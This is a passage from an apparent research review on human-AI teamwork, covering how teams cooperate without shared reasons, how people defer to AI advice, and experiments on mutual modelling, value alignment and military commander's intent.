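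Researchers could also score the same answers in two ways. Suppose a person chooses between many pairs of routes with known results. The proportion of her choices that match the agent's is a policy score, and the weights that best explain her choices give a feature score. For example, choosing Y over X implies a weight below 0.625 on finding people. A choice between routes that score (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) would show whether that weight is above 0.5. Both scores come from one kind of question, so differences in question format could not explain a gap between them. A close match between the scores would be less informative, because careless answers would affect both.

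An experiment could also change one kind of agreement without changing the other. Adding a route like W should raise people's best demonstration scores but not affect how they rank the goals. Researchers could also rerun the colour task, this time with the heat map on the grid of samples. If best demonstration then fell with distortion as clearly as it did in the grid task, the original result probably came from the display.

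## Can a team act together without understanding alike?

Teammates often act together for different reasons. Researchers who study organisations, science and law have argued that this is normal, and that little would get done if everyone had to agree on their reasons first. A person and an AI system may also be able to work together without shared reasons, at least while the work goes as expected.

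### Different reasons for the same action

In the 1980s, organisation theorists disagreed about how much meaning people must share before they can act together. In *Communication, Meaning, and Organized Action*, Donnellon, Gray and Bougon (1986) argue that people can act together while interpreting a situation differently, as long as their interpretations lead to the same action. They call such meanings "equifinal". For example, two searchers told to "keep the drone low" will both do so even if one thinks the purpose is to get clearer pictures and the other thinks it is to avoid the wind.

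Donnellon and colleagues found four ways in which people create equifinal meaning when they talk: metaphor, logical argument, raising or calming emotions, and indirect wording. Metaphors and indirect wording can be understood in more than one way, so asking everyone to explain exactly what they meant might end the agreement. A later theory, interactive team cognition, also emphasises communication and locates a team's thinking in its members' interactions.

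The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes a similar argument about law in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995). He observes that people in legal disputes try to agree on a result and a fairly narrow explanation for it, without agreeing on fundamental principles. If they disagree about an abstraction, they try to agree on something more specific. For example, two judges may agree that a factory must pay for polluting a river because its permit forbade the discharge, although one thinks the law exists to deter harm and the other to protect rights. Sunstein considers such agreements an important source of social stability.

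People can also agree on an abstract principle but not on what it requires. Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, gives freedom of speech as an example and argues that such agreements make it possible to write constitutions. Similarly, two searchers might agree on "safety first" without settling whose safety they mean, so their agreement doesn't determine where to send the drone.

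Sunstein's judges still share some reasons, because they agree that the permit forbade the discharge. A person and an AI system could likewise agree to keep the drone off the ridge in strong gusts, even if one's main goal is to find the hikers and the other's is to protect the drone.

### A museum with many purposes

The best-known case study of cooperation without consensus is *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects* (Star and Griesemer, 1989), which covers the early decades of the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology in Berkeley, California. Its director, Joseph Grinnell, studied how the environment affects evolution. Its founder and patron, Annie Alexander, wanted to preserve a record of California's wildlife and had little interest in his theories. Amateur collectors enjoyed camping and adding to their collections, the university wanted funding and prestige, and many trappers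 wanted money. Star and Griesemer conclude that "consensus is not necessary for cooperation nor for the successful conduct of work".

Grinnell made this possible partly by standardising methods. Collectors had to preserve each animal in a set way and record its habitat and when they caught it. They could do this without knowing any evolutionary theory, because the rules covered only how to collect.

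The museum also relied on what Star and Griesemer call "boundary objects", which different groups can use for their own purposes but still recognise as the same thing. They describe four types:

- **Repositories** are indexed collections, such as a library or the museum itself, from which each group can take what it needs.
- **Ideal types** are descriptions vague enough to fit many cases, such as the concept of a species.
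- **Coincident boundaries** are shared outlines with different contents. The collectors' maps of California showed trails and campsites, while the biologists' maps had the same outline but showed ecological "life zones".
- **Standardised forms** collect the same information from everyone, like the form that collectors filled in for each animal.

A search map could be a boundary object for a person and an AI system. The person might see slopes that a tired hiker would avoid, while the system stores a grid of probabilities. If both use the same grid references, the person can ask the system to search a square, and neither needs information about how the other assessed it. Lindley and colleagues accept that people and agents can cooperate while interpreting things differently, or even disagreeing, but argue that they must understand their differences well enough to coordinate.

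The museum's members did share some goals. Star and Griesemer report that many of them wanted to preserve California's nature, and that those who didn't took part for money. But payment had its limits. Alexander complained that two skulls from a trapper had arrived broken, and that it was almost impossible to persuade trappers not to hit animals on the head. A broken skull matters much less to someone selling the skin than to someone who wants to measure the skull. Instructions rarely cover every detail, and people who don't share the purpose behind them may fill the gaps badly.

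### Teammates who know different things

Teams can also benefit when their members know different things. Suppose two searchers each have time to learn 20 facts about the area. The team knows 40 facts if they divide the work but only 20 if they both learn the same ones, although dividing the work makes their models of the task less alike.

The second pair can use all 40 facts only if each searcher knows what to ask the other. The psychologist Daniel Wegner developed this idea, called transactive memory, in the 1980s. In the reviews described earlier, transactive memory predicted team performance roughly as well as similar or accurate mental models did.

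Transactive memory still requires some shared understanding, because teammates need compatible ideas about what each of them knows. Lindley and colleagues argue that people and agents should know who knows what, who can do what, and whom to rely on under which conditions.

With an AI teammate, this includes knowing when it makes mistakes. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) call the line between the cases a system gets right and those it gets wrong its "error boundary". A person who knows this boundary can decide when to accept the system's recommendation and when to override it. Their experiments examined how the simplicity of the boundary and the consistency of the system's errors affect people's understanding of the boundary and the team's performance. For example, a searcher could learn fairly quickly that a drone always misses people in snow, but would find it harder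 to learn that the drone misses some people in certain combinations of light, slope and clothing.

### Judging Mars landings with an AI adviser

Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023), in *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, tested whether people make better use of an AI system's advice when they have seen the circumstances behind it. Participants played the commander of a spacecraft orbiting Mars and decided whether to land a probe on a proposed trajectory. An "AI Mission Computer", whose answers the researchers had scripted, gave its own judgment. The experiment had two phases, each with 90 online participants. They needed no experience, but had to meet a standard in six practice rounds before judging 10 landings. Each landing had up to three stages:

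1. **Conditions.** Some participants saw information about satellite positions, dust storms and the probe's angle of entry. Others also answered a question about each. Both groups judged whether conditions were safe, then learned the computer's judgment, which was always correct. A control group skipped this stage.
2. **Trajectory.** All participants saw six charts showing, for example, the probe's heating and acceleration, and chose whether to land or abort. Half also rated each chart as good, bad or maybe.
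3. **Advice.** Participants saw whether the computer recommended landing, then made a final decision.

In the first phase, the computer's recommendation was always right. In the second, it was right 60% of the time and failed in certain weather, but nobody told the participants this. The table shows how often participants agreed with the computer about whether to land.

| | Without context | With context |
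|---|---|---|
| **AI always right, before its advice** | 60–85% | 80–95% |
| **AI always right, after its advice** | About 90% | About 90% |
| **AI right 60% of the time, before its advice** | 60–75% | 55–70% |
| **AI right 60% of the time, after wrong advice** | Highest | Lower, falling towards 40% |

When the AI was always right, context increased agreement before the advice (p = 0.0001) but had no detectable effect afterwards. Participants without context caught up because they more often changed their decision to match the AI's.

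When the AI was right only 60% of the time, context had no significant effect on agreement before the advice, or on final agreement across all landings (p = 0.08). It did reduce final agreement on landings the AI got wrong (p = 0.0006), but the participants who engaged most with the context still accepted about 40% of the wrong recommendations. Srivastava and colleagues warn that withholding context can lead to "blind deference" to a system people cannot understand.

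Context required more mental effort but did not significantly change how much participants said they trusted the AI. Rating the charts did not significantly affect agreement in either phase.

Participants with context also had the advantage of already knowing, when they first judged the trajectory, whether the computer had assessed conditions as safe. Some of their early agreement may therefore have come from following a correct hint rather than from understanding the conditions.

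The study is also weak evidence that shared understanding improves performance. Srivastava and colleagues call early agreement a "crude measure" of shared situation awareness, and they could not directly measure what participants without context understood. They infer that context improved shared awareness partly because performance improved and earlier research had linked awareness to performance. This reasoning assumes the link in question. Participants with context may simply have known more about the task. Novices could detect the AI's errors, so context might help less with subtler mistakes.

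### How deference hides in final agreement

Deference means adopting a teammate's choice without having reached it independently. If nobody who agrees with the AI at first later moves away from it, final agreement is:

F = A + (1 − A)·S

- **A** is the proportion of decisions on which the person and the AI agree before the advice.
- **S** is the proportion of their disagreements in which the person switches to the AI's choice.
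- **F** is the proportion on which they agree afterwards.

The midpoints of the first-phase ranges are about 0.73 without context and 0.88 with it, and F was about 0.9 for both, so S is roughly 0.6 without context and 0.2 with it. These estimates are rough, but they show how two groups can reach the same final agreement when one defers about three times as often.

Agreement is also better evidence that an answer is right when both teammates reached it independently. Suppose a person is right 70% of the time on a yes-or-no question, an AI system is right 80% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. Both are right in 56% of cases and both are wrong in 6%, so when they agree, they are right 56 times out of 62, or about 90% of the time. If the person always adopts the AI's answer, the two agree every time but are right only 80% of the time. They also lose the warning they would have had in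 the 38% of cases where their independent answers differed.

To detect deference, researchers need to record what people think before they see the advice, as in the aircraft-conflict and Mars experiments and *More Isn't Always Better* (2026). *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two common measures. The "switch fraction" is how often people change their first answer to the AI's. The "weight of advice" is used for answers on a continuous scale, and measures how much of the distance to the AI's answer people move. For example, if a searcher puts the chance of finding the hikers in the valley at 40%, sees the AI's estimate of 80%, and changes hers to 70%, she has moved 30 of the 40 points, a weight of 0.75.

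### How often people follow AI advice

People sometimes defer too little to AI systems. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 10 datasets with more than 41,000 human judgments on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. The AI systems were right 77% of the time. When people's first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, they adopted the AI's answer only 34% of the time. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer 80% of the time.

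Participants without context in the Mars experiment seem to have switched much more often. They had less information than a dermatologist looking at a skin lesion, so they may have had little reason to prefer their own answer.

Berger and colleagues compared giving people AI advice with a method in which a person and an AI system answer separately. If they agree, the answer stands; if not, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. This method was more accurate than giving people AI advice in all 10 datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall. They calculated this by recombining decisions that people had already made, so they did not test the method on a working team. It also needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

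When the first person and the AI disagreed, the second person sided with the AI 71% of the time if the AI was right and 53% of the time if it was wrong. People often make the same mistakes as AI systems even without seeing the AI's answers, probably because some cases mislead both. Independent agreement is therefore weaker evidence than in the calculation above, which assumed unrelated errors.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right 75% of the time. Participants followed about 72% of its correct advice and 61% of its wrong advice. Changing the interface affected how often people followed the AI, but not how well they distinguished good advice from bad. They followed 67.8% of the correct advice and 56.2% of the wrong advice with one interface, and 77.4% and 64.6% with another. Some participants would have chosen the AI's answer anyway, so not all of this agreement was deference.

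People may also fail to act on what they have noticed about an AI system. In the experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), some assistants had instructions to make false claims. Without feedback, participants relied on the helpful assistants no more than on the unhelpful ones. Yet in one of these experiments they correctly estimated that the helpful assistant had been wrong less often. In the Mars experiment, by contrast, context changed what participants did without significantly changing the trust they reported. Asking people what they think of an AI teammate is therefore a poor substitute for observing whether they follow it.

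### When conditions change

Missing context or different reasons may do a team little harm in familiar conditions. When the Mars computer was always right, participants without context eventually made about as many correct decisions as those with it. The two groups differed on the landings where the computer was wrong. This comparison did not quite test changing conditions, because the two phases had different participants and the less reliable computer was unreliable from the start. A better test would let a team work with a reliable system for a while and then introduce weather that the system could not handle.

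When conditions change, the reasons for a decision determine whether it should change too. Suppose the person avoids the ridge because she thinks the hikers are elsewhere, while the AI system avoids it because of gusts. If the wind drops, the system will change its choice and she won't. Neither will expect this disagreement unless they know each other's reasons.

People do seem to care about an AI adviser's reasons as well as its recommendations. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, had 121 people complete a questionnaire about their values and read advice on eight everyday dilemmas. One dilemma was whether to take a promotion or keep more time for one's children. For someone who put family first, the advisers might have said:

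- **Same decision and reason:** Keep the family time, because being present is how you care for your children.
- **Same decision, different reason:** Keep the family time, because it leaves you free for a bigger job offer later.
- **Different decision, same reason:** Take the promotion, because the extra money will support your children.

When participants chose whom to ask for advice, they picked the adviser that shared their reason but not their decision 40% of the time. This was 10.1 percentage points more often than the one that shared only their decision, and 8.3 points more often than the one that shared both. When they considered using the advisers for new tasks, their preferences shifted by 12.9 points towards the one that shared both. They also became more reluctant to use any of them. They rejected all three in 12% of choices for consultation and in 38% when the adviser would act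 on their behalf.

An adviser who shares someone's values but reaches a different conclusion may be useful to talk to, because the person still makes the decision, but letting that adviser act alone is riskier. However, the new tasks were hypothetical, and Park and colleagues inferred the "same" decision from the values questionnaire rather than asking participants what they would do.

Shared reasons don't guarantee that a team will adapt. If both searchers rely on the same outdated forecast, neither will notice that the wind has changed. A teammate with different information might notice, which is another advantage of dividing knowledge, but the team benefits only if that teammate realises the information matters to someone else.

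Written records can help with this. Grinnell told his students to write full notes, even if much of the information seemed unimportant, because nobody could anticipate what future researchers would need. A search plan could similarly include the facts it depends on. If it reads "Search the valley while gusts on the ridge are too strong for the drone" instead of just "Search the valley," a teammate has a reason to reconsider when the weather improves, even if they care much less about the drone.

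## What happens when people are paired with AI teammates in experiments?

Schmutz, Outland and colleagues (2024) report in *AI-teaming*, a review of research on human-AI teams, that adding an AI teammate often reduces coordination, communication and trust. Some researchers have tested whether better understanding helps by changing the information the person and the AI system have about each other, or whose priorities the system follows, and then measuring the team's results. Better understanding usually made the work easier or more pleasant, but it didn't always raise the team's score.

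### What each side knows about the other

In *Shared Mental Models in Human-Agent Team Decision Making*, Walsh (2023) tested each direction of understanding separately. The 117 participants played disaster planners who had to place a relief resource on a 10-by-10 map before a storm. They could open overlays that colour-coded each square's value for population, power cuts, flooding and the storm. An AI system marked a three-by-three box that was supposed to contain the best square. After each of 12 tasks, participants saw a score from 0 for the worst square to 100 for the best.

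Walsh used two special colours to create misunderstandings. Purple squares were evacuated areas that carried a 25-point penalty, but she told four of the five groups that these areas were densely populated and worth 50 points. Red squares had a high value but were hazard zones, where participants couldn't place anything.

Participants with a correct model of the AI system knew that it sometimes made mistakes and that it assigned purple squares a different value than they did, but they didn't know whose value was right. Those with an incorrect model believed that it was always accurate and had the same information as they did. The system's model of the participant contained only the fact that the participant couldn't use red squares. Without this fact, the system recommended the area around a red square in half the tasks.

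| Group | Person's belief about purple squares | Person's model of the AI | AI's model of the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Everything correct** | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| **Two-way** | Wrong | Correct | Correct |
| **One-way, person only** | Wrong | Correct | Missing |
| **One-way, AI only** | Wrong | Incorrect | Correct |
| **Neither** | Wrong | Incorrect | Missing |

Compared with participants who had everything right, those who were wrong about purple squares but right about the AI system scored 12.8 points lower, and those who were wrong about both scored 22.2 points lower. Each estimate has a standard error of about 5 points. Scores were 5.3 points higher when the AI system was given a correct model of the person, but this difference was not statistically significant.

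*Towards Shared Mental Models in Human-AI Teams* (Walsh and Feigh, 2023) gives preliminary results on speed and effort from the same experiment. When the AI system had no model of the person, each task took about 8.3 seconds longer and about 5.2 more clicks on the overlays. The person's model of the system had no significant effect on either measure.

In the one-way group where only the person had a correct model, people could make up for the system's bad recommendations, but they needed much more time and effort than people in the two-way group. In the one-way group where only the AI system had a correct model, people put in less effort than people in the other groups and scored significantly worse than the two-way group. Their scores also varied more, perhaps because some of them followed the system's good advice while others went for the purple squares.

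All the participants had the same goal as the AI system, so their disagreements with it were about the situation. A correct model of the system may have helped participants by letting them recognize that a disagreement existed. When a purple square scored 0, those with a correct model had a reason to doubt their own information. Over the 12 tasks, they closed much of the gap with participants who had known the truth from the start.

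These models were very limited, however. An AI system that doesn't account for red squares gives advice that nobody can follow, so people may have saved time just because the advice was better. Walsh also acknowledges that the system was too simple to count as intelligent in the usual sense. In *Impact of Team Models in Hierarchical Human-Agent Decision-Making Teams*, Narayanan and Feigh later tested a three-member team and found that an accurate model of the AI teammates improved people's decisions over time without slowing them down.

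### Teams that talk about goals and actions

Walsh's participants learned about their teammate from written instructions, but most teams have to learn about each other while working. Schelble and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Let's Think Together!*, using teams of three that allocated scarce resources in NeoCITIES, an emergency-response simulation. Some teams had one AI member, some had two, and others were all human.

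Teams with AI members built up a shared understanding over repeated work, much as human teams did, and communication sped this up. Talking about actions and stating shared goals helped human-AI teams in particular. But people trusted AI teammates less than human teammates and felt that the team shared less of its thinking. Measurements of how similar the members' mental models were gave inconsistent results.

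Schelble and colleagues varied the number of AI members but did not vary how much the teams talked. Teams that were already working well may have found it easier to discuss their actions.

### An AI chef that models its partner

An AI system can also build a model of a person from what she does. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this with an agent based on GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model. In a version of the cooking game Overcooked, a person and the agent each controlled a chef and had to make burgers in a narrow, ring-shaped kitchen without getting in each other's way. The team earned 15 to 25 points for each burger and lost 10 for each missed or wrong order.

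In one version of the agent, the language model regularly reviewed the game and wrote a short description of the person's habits, such as which orders she did first and which ingredients she liked to prepare. The agent used this description to plan its own work. The other version skipped this step. Each of the 68 participants played three games with each version, without knowing which one modelled them. Zhang and colleagues also randomly assigned each participant to one of four rules about who could send messages. The table shows the average of participants' best scores.

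| Who could send messages | Agent without a model of the person | Agent with a model of the person |
|---|---|---|
| **Both** | 163.8 | 165.0 |
| **Only the agent** | 168.5 | 169.7 |
| **Only the person** | 175.6 | 168.5 |
| **Nobody** | 177.2 | 180.8 |

Across all participants, the two agents differed by about 0.2 points on average, or roughly a hundredth of a burger. Yet participants felt that the agent with the model understood them better, by about a third of a standard deviation, and that they understood it slightly better, by 0.18 standard deviations.

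People may have adapted to whichever agent they had, so that the agent's own adaptation made little difference. In a separate test with a scripted teammate that couldn't adapt this way, the agent with the model averaged 136 points and the agent without it averaged 115.5. Each agent played only 10 games and the scores varied widely, so the difference could be due to chance, although Zhang and colleagues treat it as clear evidence that the model works.

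Using each participant's best score could also hide a benefit. If the model mainly prevented bad games, a participant's best score would be about the same with either agent.

Participants judged the agent mostly by what it did, and felt understood when it took on jobs that complemented theirs. Most participants who could send messages sent fewer than one per game on average, and many said that messages added to their workload. Teams did best when neither the human nor the agent could send messages and worst when both could. This seems to contradict the study by Schelble and colleagues, but players who are busy cooking have little time to read messages. The expert crews described earlier also talked less when they were busiest.

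### A robot that adopts a person's priorities

Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, tested the effect of agreeing on priorities. Participants played a soldier who had to search 40 sites in a town for gunmen. At each site, a drone reported the chance of a threat. The participant then decided whether to send in an armoured robot first, after hearing an AI adviser's recommendation. Entering without the robot saved the roughly 15 seconds it took to deploy, but a soldier who then met a gunman lost 5 points of health.

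The best choice depends on how someone weights health against time. If an injury counts for 10 and the delay for 3, someone who weights health and time equally should send the robot when the chance of a gunman is above 30%. Someone who weights them at 0.7 and 0.3 should send it when the chance is above about 13%. The two would disagree about every site where the chance is between 13% and 30%, even if both believed the drone.

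Each participant completed three missions, with a different adviser each time:

- **Fixed:** The adviser assumed that the participant had the same weights as it did.
- **Learning only:** The adviser estimated the participant's weights from her choices and used them to predict her behaviour, but based its recommendations on its own weights.
- **Adopting:** The adviser estimated the participant's weights and used them for its recommendations too.

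In the first experiment, with 30 people, the advisers started with an estimate of people's preferences based on earlier participants from the same population. In the second, with 24 people, they started with no information about preferences. Performance is the percentage of health and time left at the end, weighted by how important the participant had said each was.

| | Fixed | Learning only | Adopting |
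|---|---|---|---|
| **First experiment: average trust (0 to 1)** | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| **First experiment: recommendations followed (of 40)** | 36.0 | 35.3 | 36.0 |
| **First experiment: performance** | 61.5 | 60.3 | 55.8 |
| **Second experiment: average trust (0 to 1)** | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| **Second experiment: recommendations followed (of 40)** | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| **Second experiment: performance** | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

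In the first experiment, the advisers' priorities were already close to the participants', so the adopting adviser had little to learn. Participants were less willing to rely on it than on the fixed adviser. Bhat and colleagues suggest that its adjustments made it harder to predict.

In the second experiment, participants trusted the adopting adviser much more, followed about seven more of its recommendations and felt less frustrated. Performance did not differ significantly, but with only 24 people and scores that varied a lot, the experiment could easily have missed a real gain of about six points.

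Another, simpler explanation is that participants made the final decision, so they could protect the team by ignoring an adviser whose priorities differed from theirs. They rejected about 12 of the fixed adviser's 40 recommendations. If the adviser had controlled the armoured robot directly, different priorities might have done more damage.

Comparing the two experiments suggests that how closely an adviser's priorities match the team's may affect performance after all. Teams with the fixed adviser scored 61.5 when its priorities were probably close to theirs and 45.9 when they were not. But different people took part in each experiment, so this is only weak evidence.

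Following more recommendations also does not necessarily mean that people agreed with the AI more. The Mars-landing experiment recorded participants' decisions before they saw the AI's advice, but Bhat and colleagues recorded only the final choice. Some of their participants may have deferred to an adviser they had come to trust.

*Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (2023), an earlier paper from this line of research, argues that matching reward functions guarantees value alignment when a person and a robot choose from the same actions. But the adviser in the 40-site search had extra information about where threats were likely, so its recommendations could differ from what a participant with the same priorities would choose. Participants rejected about 4 of the 40 recommendations from the adviser that adopted their weights, though some of these rejections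 may have come while it was still learning those weights.

### Partners that share a score

In the original Overcooked experiments, two players make and deliver soup for a joint score. A person and an AI agent can share the goal of getting the highest score, but there are several good plans for reaching it, such as walking around the kitchen clockwise or counterclockwise.

In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained some agents by self-play, in which an agent practises with copies of itself, and others with a computer model of human play. The self-play agents played very well together, but when paired with a model of human play, they did significantly worse than the agents that had trained with such a model. Games with real people showed the same pattern, though less strongly. The agents trained with a human model gained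 their advantage by adapting to what the person did.

In the cooperative card game Hanabi, players can see everyone's cards except their own and have to help each other with a limited number of hints. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (2021), Siu and colleagues had 29 people play with an agent that followed written rules and one that had learned the game. People's scores did not differ significantly between the two agents, but they clearly preferred the rule-based agent on nearly all the subjective measures, including teamwork, trust and how easy the agent was to interpret.

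A similar gap appeared in *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2023), which recruited 148 people to play Overcooked. The paper's new agent had the best scores in three of the kitchens, but people rated it slightly below an older agent that always moved counterclockwise. Players could easily adapt to the older agent by choosing the opposite direction. Its predictability seems to have made it look like a better teammate than its scores suggested.

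A joint score doesn't guarantee that players have the same priorities, either. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a person who dislikes onions and wants to make tomato soup, even though it takes many extra steps. An agent trained only to maximise the score doesn't account for her preference and disrupts her plan.

### What newer partners achieve

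More recent agents coordinate better with strangers, largely because they train with a wider range of partners and kitchens. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, first trained a group of agents by self-play in many computer-generated kitchens. These agents developed different habits. For example, when a chef stood below a pot with an onion, some tended to move left and others to go up to the pot. The group also included partly trained versions, to represent less skilled players. The researchers then trained a new agent to work with the whole group.

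During training, the new agent also had to predict how the kitchen would look a moment later. That depends partly on what the other chef does, so to predict accurately, the agent had to anticipate its partner's moves to some extent. Its internal representations came to contain information about its partner's next movement and skill level.

In a test, 73 people played with this agent and five others in two kitchens. This agent had never trained in either kitchen, whereas four of the others had. It still earned the highest average score, and people rated it the most adaptable, the least frustrating and the least likely to get in their way. The ratings were consistent with the scores, unlike in Hanabi.

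Better prediction probably helped. When Zhang, Liang and colleagues removed the prediction task, agents from separate training runs coordinated less well with each other. But people didn't play with a version without the task, so the experiment doesn't show how much prediction contributed to the results with human players.

AI agents still coordinate less well with people than with each other. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), 40 people played 60-second games with several agents and generally scored lower than pairs of AI agents. The paper attributes this to differences in the participants' experience of Overcooked. If so, part of the gap comes from how well people play, and a better AI partner may not close that part.

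Scores can also stay the same while the division of work changes, so scores alone may not show that a person and an agent have settled into roles. In experiments described in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), pairs of people improved from game to game as they worked out a strategy. Human-AI pairs had steady scores throughout, even though the people in them tended to take over delivering the dishes instead of putting onions in the pot.

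### Training both sides

Researchers can also try to improve understanding and coordination at the same time, for example through cross-training. In *Human-Robot Cross-Training* (2013), Nikolaidis and Shah adapted this method for a person who places screws and a robot that drills them. One person may want the robot to drill each screw as soon as it is in place, while another may want to place all the screws first. The order matters less than whether the person and the robot each know what the other will do next.

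The 36 participants trained with a simulated robot. In the cross-training group, the person and the robot swapped jobs, so the person could show the robot how she wanted the drilling done. In the comparison group, people kept their own jobs and rewarded the robot for good actions. When participants then worked with a real robot, those who had cross-trained spent 71% more time moving at the same time as the robot and 41% less time idle. Their expectations also matched the robot's more closely, and they trusted it more.

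Cross-training therefore improved both understanding and joint action, but it changed several things at once, as it does in human teams. Swapping jobs gave people practice with the robot's part of the task. It also gave the robot demonstrations, which may be a better way to teach it a plan than rewards.

He, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Interaction of Thoughts*, describe an image-labelling system that keeps a shared record of how well the person and the AI each handle different kinds of image. Either can propose a way to group the images, and they negotiate over several rounds as they learn more about each other's abilities. The system then assigns each image to whichever is better at that kind.

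Building this record made teams significantly more accurate and faster, and gave people a better idea of the AI system's abilities and their own. But the record also determined who labelled each image, and those assignments could have helped the team even if the person had never learned why the system made them.

### Did understanding and performance improve together?

The table compares the main experiments. "Yes" means that understanding and performance improved together, not that understanding caused the improvement.

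| Study | Difference in understanding | Difference in joint performance | Together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Walsh: person's model of the AI** | Correct instead of incorrect | Higher scores | Yes |
| **Walsh: AI's model of the person** | Correct instead of missing | Less time and effort, but no significant change in score | Partly |
| **Schelble and colleagues** | Inconsistent similarity, and people felt that less was shared | Talk about actions and explicit goals helped | Unclear |
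| **Zhang and colleagues: burger game, 2024** | People felt better understood | No significant change in score | No |
| **Bhat and colleagues: first experiment** | Little to gain, because priorities were already close | No significant change | Not really tested |
| **Bhat and colleagues: second experiment** | The adviser adopted the person's priorities | More trust, but no significant change in performance | No |
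| **Carroll and colleagues: Overcooked** | Same goal, but only some agents had trained with a model of human play | Those agents coordinated better | Yes for habits, but a shared goal was not enough |
| **Siu and colleagues: Hanabi** | People rated the rule-based agent more highly | No significant difference in score | No |
| **Zhang, Liang and colleagues: Overcooked, 2026** | The agent predicted its partners' moves, and people found it the most adaptable | Highest score | Yes |
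| **Nikolaidis and Shah: cross-training** | Expectations matched more closely | More simultaneous work and less waiting | Yes |
| **He and colleagues** | People knew more about each side's abilities | Greater accuracy and speed | Yes |

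## What do military and aviation studies show?

Military commanders had to rely on people they could not see or question long before they had AI teammates. When a plan fails and a subordinate cannot reach headquarters, she has to act on what she thinks her commander wants. Researchers have tested how often subordinates get this right. They have also put AI systems into simulated drone crews and asked medics whether they would let an AI system make decisions about casualties.

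### Commander's intent

Under the doctrine of commander's intent, a commander tells subordinates the purpose of an operation and the result it should produce, and they choose the means if the plan fails. The US Army added the idea to its operations manual in 1982. It came from *Auftragstaktik*, a practice of the nineteenth-century German army, whose leaders gave up some control so that officers would act decisively in confusion. The commander seeks agreement on priorities and expects agreement on action to follow.

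Commanders find it hard to state a purpose without also prescribing a method. At the National Training Center in California, a brigade commander wrote a long intent statement that mostly told each unit where to go and what to attack. A unit that failed at its task would have learned little from it about what else might help. When a battalion commander asked him to clarify the mission, he answered that another task force would not be able to get through unless the battalion succeeded. That answer gave the battalion commander a goal he could pursue even if his orders became impossible to carry out.

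In *Communicating Intent and Imparting Presence*, Shattuck, an army officer, tested how well commanders communicate their intent in four active-duty battalions. Each battalion commander spent a week turning a brigade's order into his own, including a statement of intent. Four company commanders in each battalion then had a week to write their orders. Shattuck also published the research with David Woods in 2000.

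Shattuck next presented two unexpected situations. In one, the companies could not complete their missions but could still serve the battalion commander's larger aim. In the other, they succeeded easily and had to decide what to do next. Each battalion commander described what he expected the companies to do, and the company commanders separately described what they would do. The battalion commander then judged whether the answers matched.

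| Company commander's response | Episodes (of 32) |
|---|---|
| **Matched, and reflected an understanding of the intent** | 11 |
| **Matched by coincidence, after the company commander misread the information** | 3 |
| **Differed substantially, but the battalion commander accepted it as a match** | 3 |
| **Did not match** | 15 |

The battalion commanders counted 17 matches, or 53%. Shattuck, using a stricter standard, counted 11, or 34%. With so few episodes, the true rate under the stricter standard could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 52%, and the uncertainty is larger still because each company commander supplied two episodes.

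In the three coincidences, the commanders agreed on the action but not on the situation, and a record of decisions alone would have counted these cases as successes. The three lenient judgments are harder to classify. The battalion commanders accepted these answers because the company commanders were "thinking along the right lines". Since the doctrine leaves the means to the subordinate, a different action that serves the purpose ought to count as a success. If all three actions served the purpose, the success rate would be 14 out of 32, or 44%.

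The company commanders who failed to match their battalion commander's intent generally did not refer to his statement of it. But many of their errors had little to do with priorities. One wanted to move his company when there was no time, so the enemy would have hit it from the side. Others had reports about enemy units and didn't use them, or refused to act until they knew more. Some disagreed with the battalion commander about what a term such as "delay" meant. Officers most clearly failed to follow his priorities when they kept to their assigned mission even though an event elsewhere threatened the larger goal.

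The company commanders had served under their battalion commander for between one week and 21 months. Those who had served longer did not seem to match his intent more often, though 16 officers are too few to rule out a modest benefit. Shattuck recommends filming both commanders as they reason aloud about the same unexpected event, then comparing their reasons as well as their decisions to expose matches that happened by luck.

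Subordinates who fully understand the purpose can still fail to coordinate with each other. In Israel's 1956 Sinai campaign, Moshe Dayan gave his brigade commanders a target, a route and a deadline, and left the rest to them. At one point, one brigade watched while two others fought for an objective. Dayan later recognised that he had given the commanders independence but no one to coordinate their movements.

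### Giving intent to a machine

Some military systems already take instructions as statements of intent. With the US Air Force's IMPACT system, an operator chooses a "play" for what she wants to achieve, and software agents turn it into tasks for several uncrewed vehicles. According to *Human–Autonomy Teaming: Definitions, Debates, and Directions*, she can change any part of a play while it is running, and the agents reassign vehicles in keeping with her intent. She also sees the agents' options before choosing one, whereas Shattuck's battalion commanders learned what their subordinates would do only afterwards. She loses this advantage if she authorises the agents to respond to certain events automatically.

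Wray, Kirk and Folsom-Kovarik (2022), in *Improving Common Ground in Human-Machine Teaming*, describe how an operator and an agent might disagree in air defence. The agent sends a friendly aircraft to identify an unknown one by sight, but the operator wants the same aircraft to fly a patrol. Both want to protect the airspace. They suggest several explanations:

- The operator has not noticed the unknown aircraft.
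- The operator knows that someone else has already targeted it and expects it to be destroyed.
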